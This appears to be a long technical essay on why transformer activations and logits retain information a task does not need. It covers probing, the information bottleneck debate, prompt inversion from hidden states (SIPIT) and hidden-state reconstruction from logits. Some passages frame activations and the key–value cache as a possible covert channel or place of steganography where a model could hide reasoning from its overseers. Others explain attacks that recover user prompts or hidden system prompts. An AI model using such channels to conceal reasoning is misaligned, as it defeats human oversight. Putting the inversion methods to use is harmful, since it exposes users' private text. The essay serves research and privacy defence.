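# Task-irrelevant information in model activations as a channel for hidden influence

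## What it means for activations to carry information a task does not need

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of intermediate calculations. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. There is one list of them for each layer or, in a language model, for each layer at each position in the text. Activations usually hold far more information about the input than the output requires. For example, when a model answers a yes/no question about one object in a picture, a researcher can often estimate from its activations how many other objects the picture contains. The number of other objects is task-irrelevant information, meaning information about the input or context that a correct answer to the current task does not depend on.

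Researchers disagree about how much this extra information matters. It might have no effect, or it might influence the model's output, reach people who should not have it, or give the model a place to hide information. Judging these possibilities requires knowing something about how the information gets into activations, and therefore about the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

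### From input to activations

A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. Each position then has its own running vector, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. An attention sublayer brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward sublayer then works on each position separately. Layers pass results along only through the residual stream, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes as the "unique channel" between components.

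Each layer adds its output to a shared vector, the residual stream, without overwriting what was there. Elhage and colleagues point out that information, once added, persists unless another layer deletes it, which it can do by adding the negative of what an earlier layer wrote. They saw hints that some components do this, but a network has to learn to do it. The residual stream also has room for a lot of information. In Gaperon, the language model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, there are 32 layers and the stream has 4,096 numbers at each position. At the common 16 bits per number, that is 65,536 bits for every position at every layer. Elhage and colleagues still expect competition for the space, because the layers contain far more neurons than the stream has dimensions.

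The model chooses the next token using only the final vector at the last position. Each position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the whole input. A matrix converts the last position's vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, and the software samples a token from them, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains.

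To write a text, the model repeats this process once per token. Attention uses a query, a key and a value vector for each position. The layer compares the current position's query with the keys of all positions so far, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted average of the values. The keys and values of past tokens do not change, so the software stores them in a key–value cache instead of recomputing them, and computes only the new token's entries at each step, as *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes. Later positions can therefore use not only the earlier words but also whatever the stored keys and values retain of the earlier residual stream. Anyone with the model's weights and the same text could recompute the cache, so it is not secret in principle, but its contents do not appear in the text.

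Images enter the model in a similar way. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes models in which a separate network, called a vision encoder, turns an image into a grid of feature vectors. A small merging network then compresses each two-by-two block of these vectors into one visual token as wide as a word's vector. The system also adds features from three depths of the encoder to the residual stream in the first three layers of the language model. After that, visual and text tokens go through the same layers.

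### Counting what a task needs

Information theory can measure the surplus. The mutual information between A and B, written I(A;B), is how much learning one reduces uncertainty about the other, on average. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information gained by learning the result of a fair coin toss.

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, used this quantity to say what makes a good summary. Call the input X, the representation T and the thing to predict Y. The best T minimises

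I(X;T) − β·I(T;Y)

The first term penalizes every bit of information that T keeps about the input. The second rewards every bit T keeps about the target, weighted by a β chosen by whoever sets up the problem. When β is zero, the best representation maps every input to the same value and keeps nothing. As β rises, finer detail becomes worth keeping if it helps to predict Y. T can never hold more information about Y than X did, as the review *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) notes, because T is derived only from X.

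Suppose someone shows a model a picture and asks whether it contains a sphere. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) put similar questions to three vision-language models in *What do your logits know?*, an Apple study whose images included computer-generated scenes from the CLEVR dataset. Each object in those scenes has one of eight colours, one of two materials (metal or rubber) and one of two sizes. A variable with N possible values can carry at most log₂ N bits, a bound derived in *The deterministic information bottleneck* (2016), so the yes/no answer carries at most 1 bit. The sphere's colour can carry up to 3 bits, and its material and size up to 1 bit each, for a total of up to 5 bits that the answer does not need. A CLEVR scene contains three to ten objects, and the colour, material and size of each of the others add further information that the answer does not need.

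To calculate the objective, assume that half the pictures contain one sphere and half contain none, and that all 32 combinations of colour, material and size are equally common. Three candidate representations then compare as follows.

| What T keeps | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether there is a sphere | 1 | 1 | 1 − β |
| That, plus the sphere's colour, material and size | 3.5 | 1 | 3.5 − β |

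The richest representation holds 3.5 bits rather than 6 because the five extra bits exist only in the half of the pictures that have a sphere. It scores 2.5 worse than the bare yes/no representation whatever β is, because the extra information doesn't help predict the answer. Once β exceeds 1, the bare yes/no representation is the best of the three. In *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck*, Federici, Dutta and colleagues (2020) call I(T;Y) predictive information. They call the rest of what T keeps, I(X;T|Y), superfluous information, which is what T still reveals about the input to someone who already knows the answer. In the richest representation, 1 bit is predictive and 2.5 bits are superfluous.

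Researchers dispute whether training pushes networks to discard information a task does not need, and the models in the Apple study were far from doing so. Fedzechkina and colleagues trained probes, small models that predict a property from activations, to estimate the number of other objects in the scene, though the study's questions never concerned those objects. Using the best layer of Qwen3-VL-8B, the probes had an average error of 0.6, against 2.0 for the baseline.

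### Where the task ends

The result of that calculation depends on the choice of Y. Tishby and colleagues give the example of a speech recording, for which the relevant variable is the transcript if the task is speech recognition and the speaker's identity if the task is speaker identification. In the picture example, Y changes if the user next asks "What colour is it?", and three bits that were superfluous become the whole answer.

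A general-purpose model cannot rule out such questions. Fedzechkina and colleagues observe that it has to support targets nobody knows in advance, and they leave open what Y, the target variable in an information bottleneck, would be for such a model. Because tokens cannot attend to later ones, an image placed before the question produces the same activations at its own positions whatever the question is. The network therefore cannot use the question to select which information to discard at those positions.

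The ambiguity can arise without a second question, or even a user. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) investigates why language models, which are trained to predict the next token, also compute things that do not help predict it. The paper calls a feature useless if some optimal predictor of the next token could do without it. One of its toy tasks starts with a run of random tokens and continues with tokens drawn from whichever were most frequent in that run. Small transformers learned to represent a running tally of the most frequent token during the random run, even though the tally is no help there because nothing can predict a random token.

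Rofin and colleagues attribute this to two ways that later positions shape earlier activations during training. Later positions can attend to earlier ones, so training favors features at earlier positions that reduce errors at later ones ("pre-caching"). The network also applies the same parameters at every position, so a calculation that is useful at one position also runs at positions where it is not ("circuit sharing"). When they blocked both routes, probes found the weakest trace of the tally.

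How much language models pre-cache features for later tokens seems to depend on model size. In *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared pre-caching with a "breadcrumbs" hypothesis, in which features that serve the present token also happen to be useful later. Their experiments favoured breadcrumbs for small models like GPT-2, while pre-caching became non-negligible in larger ones. Since a feature that is useless for the next word may be useful for the paragraph, anyone who calls information irrelevant ought to specify whether they mean irrelevant to the next token, to this answer or to the conversation.

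### Present, decodable, used, readable

When people say that a model "encodes" a fact, or that the fact is "in" its activations, they can mean at least four different things.

The weakest claim is that the information is present, meaning that the activation and the fact have some mutual information. This condition is easy to meet. In a deterministic model, the complete input determines every later activation. Hidden states therefore contain no information that the input lacked, as *Before the Choice* (2026) stresses, but the model can organise that information in different ways. The paper treats reconstruction from the input as an essential baseline for this reason. If a probe can recover the sphere's colour equally well from the raw picture, its success on the activations shows little about what the model has done.

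Saying that information is decodable is a stronger claim than saying that activations carry it, and it is always relative to a decoder. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, give the example of encryption, which may remove none of a text's information yet make it very hard to extract for any reader with limited computing power. They build on the idea of usable information, which counts only what a given class of decoders can extract. A probe is one such decoder, and a powerful probe can mislead by learning the property itself instead of finding it in the activations. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises a check that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. Researchers give every word a random label, train the same kind of probe to predict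 those labels, and measure how much more accurate the probe is on the real property than on the random labels.

None of this establishes that the model uses the information. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence-reading networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one version of the task, they kept only sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so that tense could not help with any judgement. In the simplest of their networks, a probe could still identify the tense of new sentences about 82% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. The figure was practically the same when the training sentences had mixed tenses. Much of the tense information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with, since the probe's accuracy dropped to about 60% when the word vectors started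 from random values. The networks were small and used pre-transformer architectures, and Ravichander and colleagues left transformers to later work, but the result still shows that we cannot infer that a model relies on information just because a probe can find it.

To show that a model uses information in an activation, an experimenter has to edit or remove part of the activation and check whether the model's behaviour changes. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* describes one such method, the amnesic probing of Elazar and colleagues (2021). It removes the directions in activation space that encode a property and measures the effect on behaviour, with a control run that removes the same number of random directions. Elazar and colleagues concluded that a probe's accuracy in reading a property does not correlate with the property's importance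 to the task.

Who can read the information is a separate question. Staff with full access to the model can probe the residual stream, which Fedzechkina and colleagues call white-box access. Customers see the text, and in many commercial services they can also obtain the top 20 logits, a form of grey-box access. The developer could easily decode the sphere's size even if a customer could not. An outsider might also recover a fact that played no part in the answer but be unable to recover one that decided it. Evidence for one of the four is at best weak evidence for another.

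### Who means the information to get out

When information does get out, it matters whether anyone intended the transfer, and computer security has separate terms for the different cases. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines three of them. In a *side channel*, an attacker infers a secret from the incidental effects of a running program, such as its execution time or power consumption. Only the attacker intends the transfer. In a *covert channel*, two cooperating entities pass information in violation of the security policy, over a path that is itself unintended or unauthorised. A *covert storage channel* is a variant in which one entity writes to a storage location that the other later reads. The key–value cache would fit that description if a model stored information there, against its developer's rules, for later positions to read.

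Steganography hides the existence of a message. Under the classical definition, which Anwar and colleagues restate, a message with hidden content must be statistically indistinguishable from an ordinary one, so that nobody can detect the content. The founding example is two prisoners who want to coordinate an escape through messages that a warden reads. A covert channel does not have to meet this standard and can be obvious to anyone who looks in the right place.

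In the sphere example, a customer who works out the colour from logits that the model happened to produce is exploiting a side channel. Someone who trains the model to raise the logit of an unrelated token whenever the sphere is blue, so that a partner program can detect it, has built a covert channel. Hiding the colour in the word choice of an ordinary-looking caption would be steganography.

It is awkward to call a signal "intended" when the sender is a model. We can avoid settling whether models have intentions by asking whether the signal is there because of its effect on a reader, for example because training rewarded that effect. A side channel's signal is not there for that reason, so it would be the same if nobody ever read it.

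Four views of this surplus information recur in the research. The first is that it is a normal by-product of training large networks for many purposes at once. The second is that it is a privacy leak, since people may be able to recover facts about an input that its owner never agreed to reveal. The third is that activations give a model room to hide messages or reasoning from the people responsible for it. The fourth is that the surplus is useful for oversight, because an overseer may be able to read in the activations what the model does not write down. A person can consistently hold all four views, since they are about where the information comes from and what different parties can do with it.

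## The view that leftover information is a normal by-product

The least alarming explanation for surplus information is that networks keep it because nothing makes them remove it. A network has to learn to delete a fact from its activations, and training encourages this only when the fact causes errors. On this view, it is normal to find the colour of a sphere in a model's activations, and finding it is not by itself a reason to think that the colour affects anything. For several years, though, an influential theory predicted that training would remove such information.

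### The dispute over compression

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proposed that each layer of a well-trained network drops input detail that does not help to predict the label. Their argument concerned generalization, meaning performance on examples outside the training data. A representation can look more informative on the n training examples than it really is. The worst-case size of this error is proportional to K/√n, where K is roughly 2^I(X;T) and I(X;T) is the number of bits the representation keeps about the input. Each superfluous bit therefore doubles K, and restoring the original bound takes four times as many examples. In the sphere example, the richest representation kept 2.5 superfluous bits, which would multiply the examples needed by 32. Tishby and Zaslavsky concluded that networks must compress their input to generalize.

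Two years later, *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) reported seeing this happen. The network took 12 binary inputs, which allow 4,096 possible patterns, and its hidden layers narrowed from 12 neurons to 2. The neurons used tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. To estimate mutual information, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided that range into 30 equal bins and recorded which bins the neurons' outputs fell into for each input. The layers gained information about the label for the first few hundred passes through the training data, then lost information about the input over thousands more. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the loss to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates a network using small random batches of examples. Once the training error is small, the updates are mostly noise,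 and they argued that this noise removes irrelevant detail.

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) reran the experiment with the original code and got the same result. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, a widely used function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the compression phase disappeared.

Saxe and colleagues explained the difference between tanh and ReLU with a model that has one hidden neuron. As its weight grows, tanh pushes nearly all outputs towards −1 or 1, so they fall into the two end bins and the estimated mutual information drops to about one bit. ReLU has no upper limit, so its positive outputs spread over more and more bins and the estimate keeps rising. But the bins exist only in the researchers' calculation. The network uses the unbinned values, and for continuous inputs the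 true mutual information is generally infinite. Saxe and colleagues also found compression when they trained on all the data at once, with no randomness in the updates, and some networks that compressed still overfitted their training data.

One of their experiments does support part of the original idea. They trained a network on 30 inputs that determined the answer and 70 that contributed only noise. Information about the noise inputs rose at first and then fell, although total information about the input showed no compression phase. Networks can evidently learn to suppress input that is always harmful. Few facts in a prompt are like that, since most would help answer some question.

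The argument became heated. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) quotes a public response to Saxe and colleagues that said they "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". It also cites a 2020 review by Geiger, which counted six studies that had observed a compression phase, six that had not (one co-written by Schwartz-Ziv) and nine with mixed results.

Better estimates did not fully support either side. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, found compression in networks without saturating functions like tanh, but the amount varied widely from one random starting point to another. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, explained what these studies had been measuring. They proved that in a deterministic network the true mutual information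 between input and layer is vacuous, so it cannot track what training does. The binned estimate falls when inputs of the same class move closer together in activation space, because the inputs remain different but are harder to tell apart once their activations are grouped into coarse bins.

In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) studied the same question in language models by applying a softened form of binning to saved training checkpoints of OLMo2, an open model family. In the versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters, information about the output rose first, then information about the input slowly fell. The 1-billion-parameter version never compressed properly. Across 47 open models, those closer to the information bottleneck's optimum tended to score better on benchmarks (correlation 0.52).

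Conklin and colleagues conclude that language models keep only what is relevant to their training objective. This is compatible with the by-product view because the objective is to predict text in general, and a great deal of information is relevant to that. Their estimates also cover only the current token and up to three before it, because longer sequences recur too rarely to measure. A model could blur distinctions between short phrases, as these measurements suggest, and still carry many facts that a particular answer does not need.

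### Why transformers keep so much

The network that Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby studied had to lose some information, because its input carried 12 bits and two neurons with 30 bins each can register at most log₂ 900, or 9.8 bits. A transformer's residual stream does not narrow in this way, and each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it. Fedzechkina and colleagues cite these residual connections as a reason to expect little compression.

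A layer with a residual connection turns x into x + f(x), where f is whatever the layer computes. If the output of f always changes by less than its input does, two different vectors x and y can't give the same result, because f(x) − f(y) is too small to cancel x − y. Nothing guarantees that a trained transformer's layers meet this condition, but the example shows how residual connections tend to keep different inputs distinct.

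A model also gains little by deleting a fact that the next question may require. Keeping the fact takes no extra memory, because the residual stream and the key–value cache take up the same space whatever they hold. Deletion would help if facts interfered with one another badly enough, which is presumably why models delete some of them.

### Different prompts, different activations

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, a transformer language model almost surely gives different prompts different vectors at the last position, so each vector retains enough information to distinguish its prompt from any other. "Almost surely" means with probability one over the model's random initial weights. A function is injective if it never gives two different inputs the same output.

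The proof begins with smoothness. The standard components of a transformer are real-analytic functions of the weights, which means that near any point a convergent power series describes them exactly. Combining such functions gives another, so the whole model is real-analytic too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, in the way that a curve on a page has no area. Now take two different prompts, s and s′, write θ for the weights and r for the final vector at the last position, and define

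h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The two prompts collide, meaning they share a vector, exactly when h is zero. To show that h is not zero everywhere, Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the weights that separates the prompts. For example, if the prompts first differ at an early token, they set an attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to that token. The weights that make the two prompts collide therefore form a set with no volume.

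Developers initialise a model's weights by drawing them from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian, which gives probability zero to any set of weights with no volume. The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite, so there are finitely many pairs of prompts and the result holds for all of them at once.

It remains to show that training cannot produce a collision. Each step of gradient descent replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss and η is the step size. This update is also real-analytic. Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the update stretches or shrinks volume around a point, is zero only on a set with no volume. Everywhere else the update is locally reversible, so it cannot map a set of weights that has volume onto a set with no volume. The probability of a collision is therefore still zero after any finite number of steps.

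Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in six existing models. They compared the last-position vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no pair within one millionth of each other, their threshold for a collision. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last.

The theorem describes an idealised model that computes with real numbers. The proof does not cover quantisation, which rounds numbers to fewer bits, or ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, because neither is real-analytic. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in their tests when they rounded the weights to 4 bits. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, rounded the activations instead and found no collisions at 8 bits but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Von Strauss also points out that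 the guarantee for training does not cover clipping or low-precision updates, which are common in practice. The theorem covers only text prompts, so it does not apply to the sphere pictures. Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision models as an open problem.

The theorem cannot hold fully for long prompts on real hardware. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can take 2^65,536 values. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 128,000, the size of Llama-3.1-8B's, takes about 17 bits, so there are more possible 3,900-token prompts than vectors, and some prompts must share a vector. "Lossless" is therefore too strong a word for the models people run, though this hardly matters for ordinary text because nearly all of those prompts are gibberish.

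### Reading the prompt back

Nikolaou and colleagues used the theorem to build an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from its activations. In their example, the vocabulary has three tokens (a, b and c) and the hidden prompt is "a b". The attacker has the model and the activations from one layer at both positions.

The activation at the first position depends only on the first token. The attacker runs the model on "a", "b" and "c", and finds that only "a" reproduces the observed vector. For the second position, the attacker tries "a a", "a b" and "a c", and only "a b" matches. Recovering both tokens takes at most six trials. A prompt of T tokens takes at most T × V trials, where V is the vocabulary size, whereas the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with T.

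In practice the algorithm uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. On GPT-2 Small it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error. This took 28 seconds on average, compared with more than an hour when trying tokens in random order. It also recovered all 50 ten-token prompts from a version of Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position.

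SIPIT needs the activations at every position because each match depends on having recovered the tokens before it. The theorem implies that the last position's vector alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues offer no efficient way to recover the prompt from it. Someone with only that vector would have to search whole prompts, which is infeasible for anything longer than a few words. Having the earlier activations makes recovery practical, but it doesn't change how much information the last vector contains.

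If every prompt has its own vector, that vector contains every fact about the prompt, including its third word and whether its letter count is even. Mutual information cannot distinguish facts the model has organised for later use from those that merely remain in the activation, a problem Goldfeld and colleagues identified in the compression debate. It is more useful to ask who can extract a fact with the resources they have, and whether the model uses it.

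### Why decodable does not mean used

Probes can show that information can be extracted from a network's activations, but not whether the network uses it. Researchers knew this well before the injectivity theorem. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks use random labels to guard against probes that memorise, but they cannot show whether the network uses what a probe finds. Ravichander and colleagues, for instance, recovered verb tense even though it did not help with the task.

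Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses the information in its representations. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar and colleagues erased properties such as part of speech from a language model's representations and measured the effect on its word predictions. Their procedure removes the target information through repeated projections, which can distort the rest of the representation. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the experiments with two other removal methods. Both passed information control tests in two settings, unlike the original procedure. The early findings about particular properties therefore need some caution, but the method is now more reliable.

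In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied the same distinction to a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to answer true/false questions incorrectly and used a sparse autoencoder, which splits an activation into thousands of separate features. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. The top 100 of each ranking had only 12 features in common. Deleting features that ranked highly on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for the same number of features that ranked highly only for probe alignment and 1% for random features. Over five repeated runs, the gap between the first two groups was smaller, at 10.5% against 5.9%, so the features that ranked highly only for probe alignment still had a weak effect on the answers.

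Results from a vision model more cleanly separate what probes can read from what affects the output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer transformer to count black shapes in an image, then copied activations from a run on one image into a run on another to see whether the model's count changed. In the final layers, probes could read the total count from the patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, but copying those patches' activations did not change the model's count. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly on the same patches, but copying their activations could change the count from 1 to 2.

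The middle-layer result weakens the view that leftover information is harmless. If activations that a probe reads badly can still steer the output, a failed probe doesn't rule out harm. Nor does a successful probe prove that the model uses the information. Results for one model also may not carry over to another. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compared Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, two models that handle both images and text. Probes were almost perfect at every layer of both models, but editing activations along a single direction had a clear effect in Chameleon-7B and no reliable effect in BAGEL.

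The by-product view is therefore right that we should expect a transformer to retain task-irrelevant information, and finding a fact with a probe is weak evidence that it affects the model's behaviour. Whether the retained information is harmless is a separate question, and testing it requires an intervention for each fact and each behaviour. Tiwari and colleagues measured a single true/false choice, and features that barely affected that choice might still affect an essay or the next answer in the same conversation.

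### Unused information can still matter

A model may keep a fact it doesn't currently need because the fact could be useful later. The sphere's colour may have no effect when the model answers "yes", but later positions can still access it through the key–value cache if the user then asks about it. An experiment on the first answer would correctly show that the colour was unused there, but would not show whether later answers use it.

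Information in activations can also matter when the model doesn't use it. Someone who obtains activations from a leaked cache, or from a service that shares intermediate results, can still use SIPIT to recover the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues call hidden states "the prompt in disguise" and argue that companies storing or transmitting them should have the same data-protection duties as they have for the text itself. In 2024 Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a language model's weights are not personal data, because training turns text into abstract mathematical representations. Nikolaou and colleagues reply that this reasoning applies to the weights but not to activations computed from a user's prompt, since those activations still determine the user's exact words.

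## The view that leftover information is a privacy leak

Activations that determine a user's exact words endanger privacy only if someone else can obtain them. People who regard leftover information as a privacy leak think this happens more easily than developers assume. Their concern does not depend on how, or whether, the model uses the information, because some of it survives into parts of the system that unauthorised people can read. Fedzechkina and colleagues describe the danger as users learning things that the model's owner assumed were inaccessible. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) criticise the common engineering assumption that a vector of numbers is too opaque to reveal the words behind it, and that sending the vector instead of the text therefore protects the user.

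This kind of leak requires someone who can see some of the model's numbers but not its input. A person who uploads a photograph learns nothing new by decoding it from the logits. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) gives two more realistic cases. In distributed inference, several computers each run part of a model, and whoever runs the last part sees the output without the prompt. In a web service, the company often puts a hidden system prompt, which contains standing instructions, before each user's message, and a user can collect many outputs that depend on it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that secrets can also leak through ordinary written answers. The numbers behind the text usually carry far more information, however.

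### How the Apple study worked

Fedzechkina and colleagues measured how much of a picture a probe can recover at several stages between the residual stream and a one-word answer. They tested Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama-3.2-11B and LLaVA-7B on 2,400 CLEVR scenes, 300 for each number of objects from three to ten, and on copies with three kinds of visual noise at increasing strength. For each object, they asked the model whether the object was in the image and told the model to reply in one word. The question named the object by its shape and just enough adjectives to single it out, such as "gray rubber cube". They asked an equal number of questions about objects that were not in the image. The study also used photographs from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object.

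The researchers recorded the model's hidden states (the residual stream at each layer) and final logits just before it produced its first word. They also used the tuned lens to estimate what the model would have predicted at each earlier layer.

The tuned lens improves on the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The logit lens takes the unembedding matrix W, which normally turns the final layer's vector into logits, and applies it to an intermediate layer's vector instead. This gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. But W suits the final layer, and an intermediate layer may arrange its information differently. Belrose and colleagues therefore added a learned correction in 2023. For the vector h at layer l, the tuned lens computes

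logits(l) = W(A(l)·h + b(l))

Here A(l) is a matrix and b(l) a vector, both trained so that the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer form a trajectory with two numbers per layer. On the photographs, the probability of "yes" was often high in the middle layers even when heavy noise had pushed it down by the last layer.

The researchers then trained probes on each kind of data and tested them on images not used in training. Most of the probes were linear, meaning they could only take weighted sums of their inputs. In this study, the top k logits are the scores of the k tokens that scored highest anywhere in the training data. This set of tokens is fixed, so each input to the probe always belongs to the same token.

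### What the probes recovered

The table below shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on the CLEVR scenes. The first three columns give balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the possible answers) for the object in the question. The last column gives the average error in estimating the number of other objects in the scene, so lower is better.

| What the probe could see | Colour | Material | Size | Error in number of other objects |
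|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Hidden states, best layer | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Tuned-lens trajectory for "yes" and "no" | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 1.13 |
| Top 2 logits | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| As many logits as layers | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 1.51 |
| Twice as many logits as layers | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.27 |
| Fifteen times as many logits as layers | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
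| The same, with only 20 values visible per answer | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 1.55 |

The top two logits, for "yes" and "no", reveal almost nothing about the object's colour. A probe given about as many logits as the model has layers (a few dozen) predicts the colour practically as well as one given the whole hidden state. Someone who can see those logits can therefore learn the colour without access to the model's internals.

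The colour result is hard to interpret, however, because the question often states the colour. About 89% of the questions contained at least one adjective, as in "yellow sphere", so a probe may be recovering the question's wording rather than information from the picture. Fedzechkina and colleagues checked for this by testing mentioned and unmentioned attributes separately. The probes could predict unmentioned attributes above chance from the dozen or so variants of "yes" and "no", and with high accuracy when the number of logits was half the number of layers, but they did better on mentioned attributes. So the logits leak facts from the picture that nobody asked about, but the 0.84 for colour overstates how well.

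A set of final logits twice as large as the number of layers contains as many values as the tuned-lens trajectory, so the two can be compared fairly. The logits revealed more about the colour of the object in the question, roughly as much about its material and size, and somewhat less about the number of other objects. Some customers can request logits, whereas computing a trajectory requires access to the model's internals. The logits are therefore easier to obtain and reveal at least as much about the object in the question.

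Leakage about the other objects was much weaker. The study also tested how well one could predict whether any of them had a particular colour, shape, material or size. Using the best hidden layer, balanced accuracy on these four attributes ranged from 0.65 to 0.87, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Using as many logits as layers, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.57. Even with fifteen times as many logits, accuracy on two of the four stayed practically at chance. The logits favour information about the object in the question, which is roughly consistent with the information bottleneck, though the bottleneck would also remove the unmentioned facts about that object.

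To imitate a commercial interface that shows only 20 logits, Fedzechkina and colleagues kept the 20 highest values for each answer and replaced the rest with the lowest of those 20. Colour accuracy fell to 0.48, still four times chance. The same test gave 0.56 for LLaVA-7B and 0.36 for Llama-3.2-11B. For the number of other objects, the error was 1.55, not far below the baseline. The researchers say the probes reliably recover many attributes in this setting, which seems too strong to me for anything except colour and perhaps shape.

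One attribute of the photographs, whether a person was in the picture, was closer to a real privacy concern. For Qwen3-VL-8B, probes detected this with a balanced accuracy of 0.94 from hidden states, 0.73 from twice as many logits as layers, and 0.92 from thirteen times as many logits as layers. When only 20 values were visible, accuracy was at most 0.58, compared with 0.50 for guessing. These results suggest that a full set of logits reveals quite a lot about a photograph, while a list of 20 reveals little.

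Some of the study's other claims go further than its results support. Fedzechkina and colleagues write that probes can predict the level and type of visual noise "with high accuracy from even the top-2 logits", but the gains over baseline were modest. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the mean squared error for the noise level was 0.78 against a baseline of 1.00, and balanced accuracy on the noise type was 0.37, against 0.33 for guessing. The other two models had almost the same error on the level and scored about 0.50 on the type. Fedzechkina and colleagues also describe accuracy on the object's attributes as peaking when the probe uses as many logits as the model has layers, but in Qwen3-VL-8B accuracy on material kept rising with more logits, from 0.62 to 0.82.

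The choice of probe may explain part of the mismatch over noise. In an April 2026 version of the study, using small neural networks as probes cut the error on the noise level from 0.78 to 0.24 for Qwen3-VL-8B. But on colour, the same kind of probe fell to chance when given fifteen times as many logits as the model has layers, while the linear probe scored 0.85. A low score may therefore mean only that the attacker chose the wrong probe.

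### Why logits reveal so much

Logits look like a narrow summary of the model's state, but a full set of them contains nearly everything in the final hidden vector. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, prove this with a short argument. Write h for the final vector, which has D entries, and w(i) for the row of the unembedding matrix that belongs to token i. The logit of token i is the dot product w(i)·h. Turning logits into probabilities loses only one thing, a constant added to every logit, and subtracting one log-probability from another cancels that constant:

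log p(i) − log p(j) = (w(i) − w(j))·h

Each difference is one linear equation in the D unknown entries of h. With D + 1 log-probabilities, an attacker has D equations, which is normally enough to calculate h. An attacker who does not know the unembedding matrix can still obtain h up to a linear transformation, which is enough for a probe. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, Nazir and colleagues estimate that an attacker needs about 4,600 log-probabilities.

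By the same argument, a limit of 20 log-probabilities helps. They give only 19 equations for a vector with thousands of entries, plus whatever the choice of tokens reveals. An attacker can't reconstruct the vector from one such answer, though a particular fact may still affect those 19 values.

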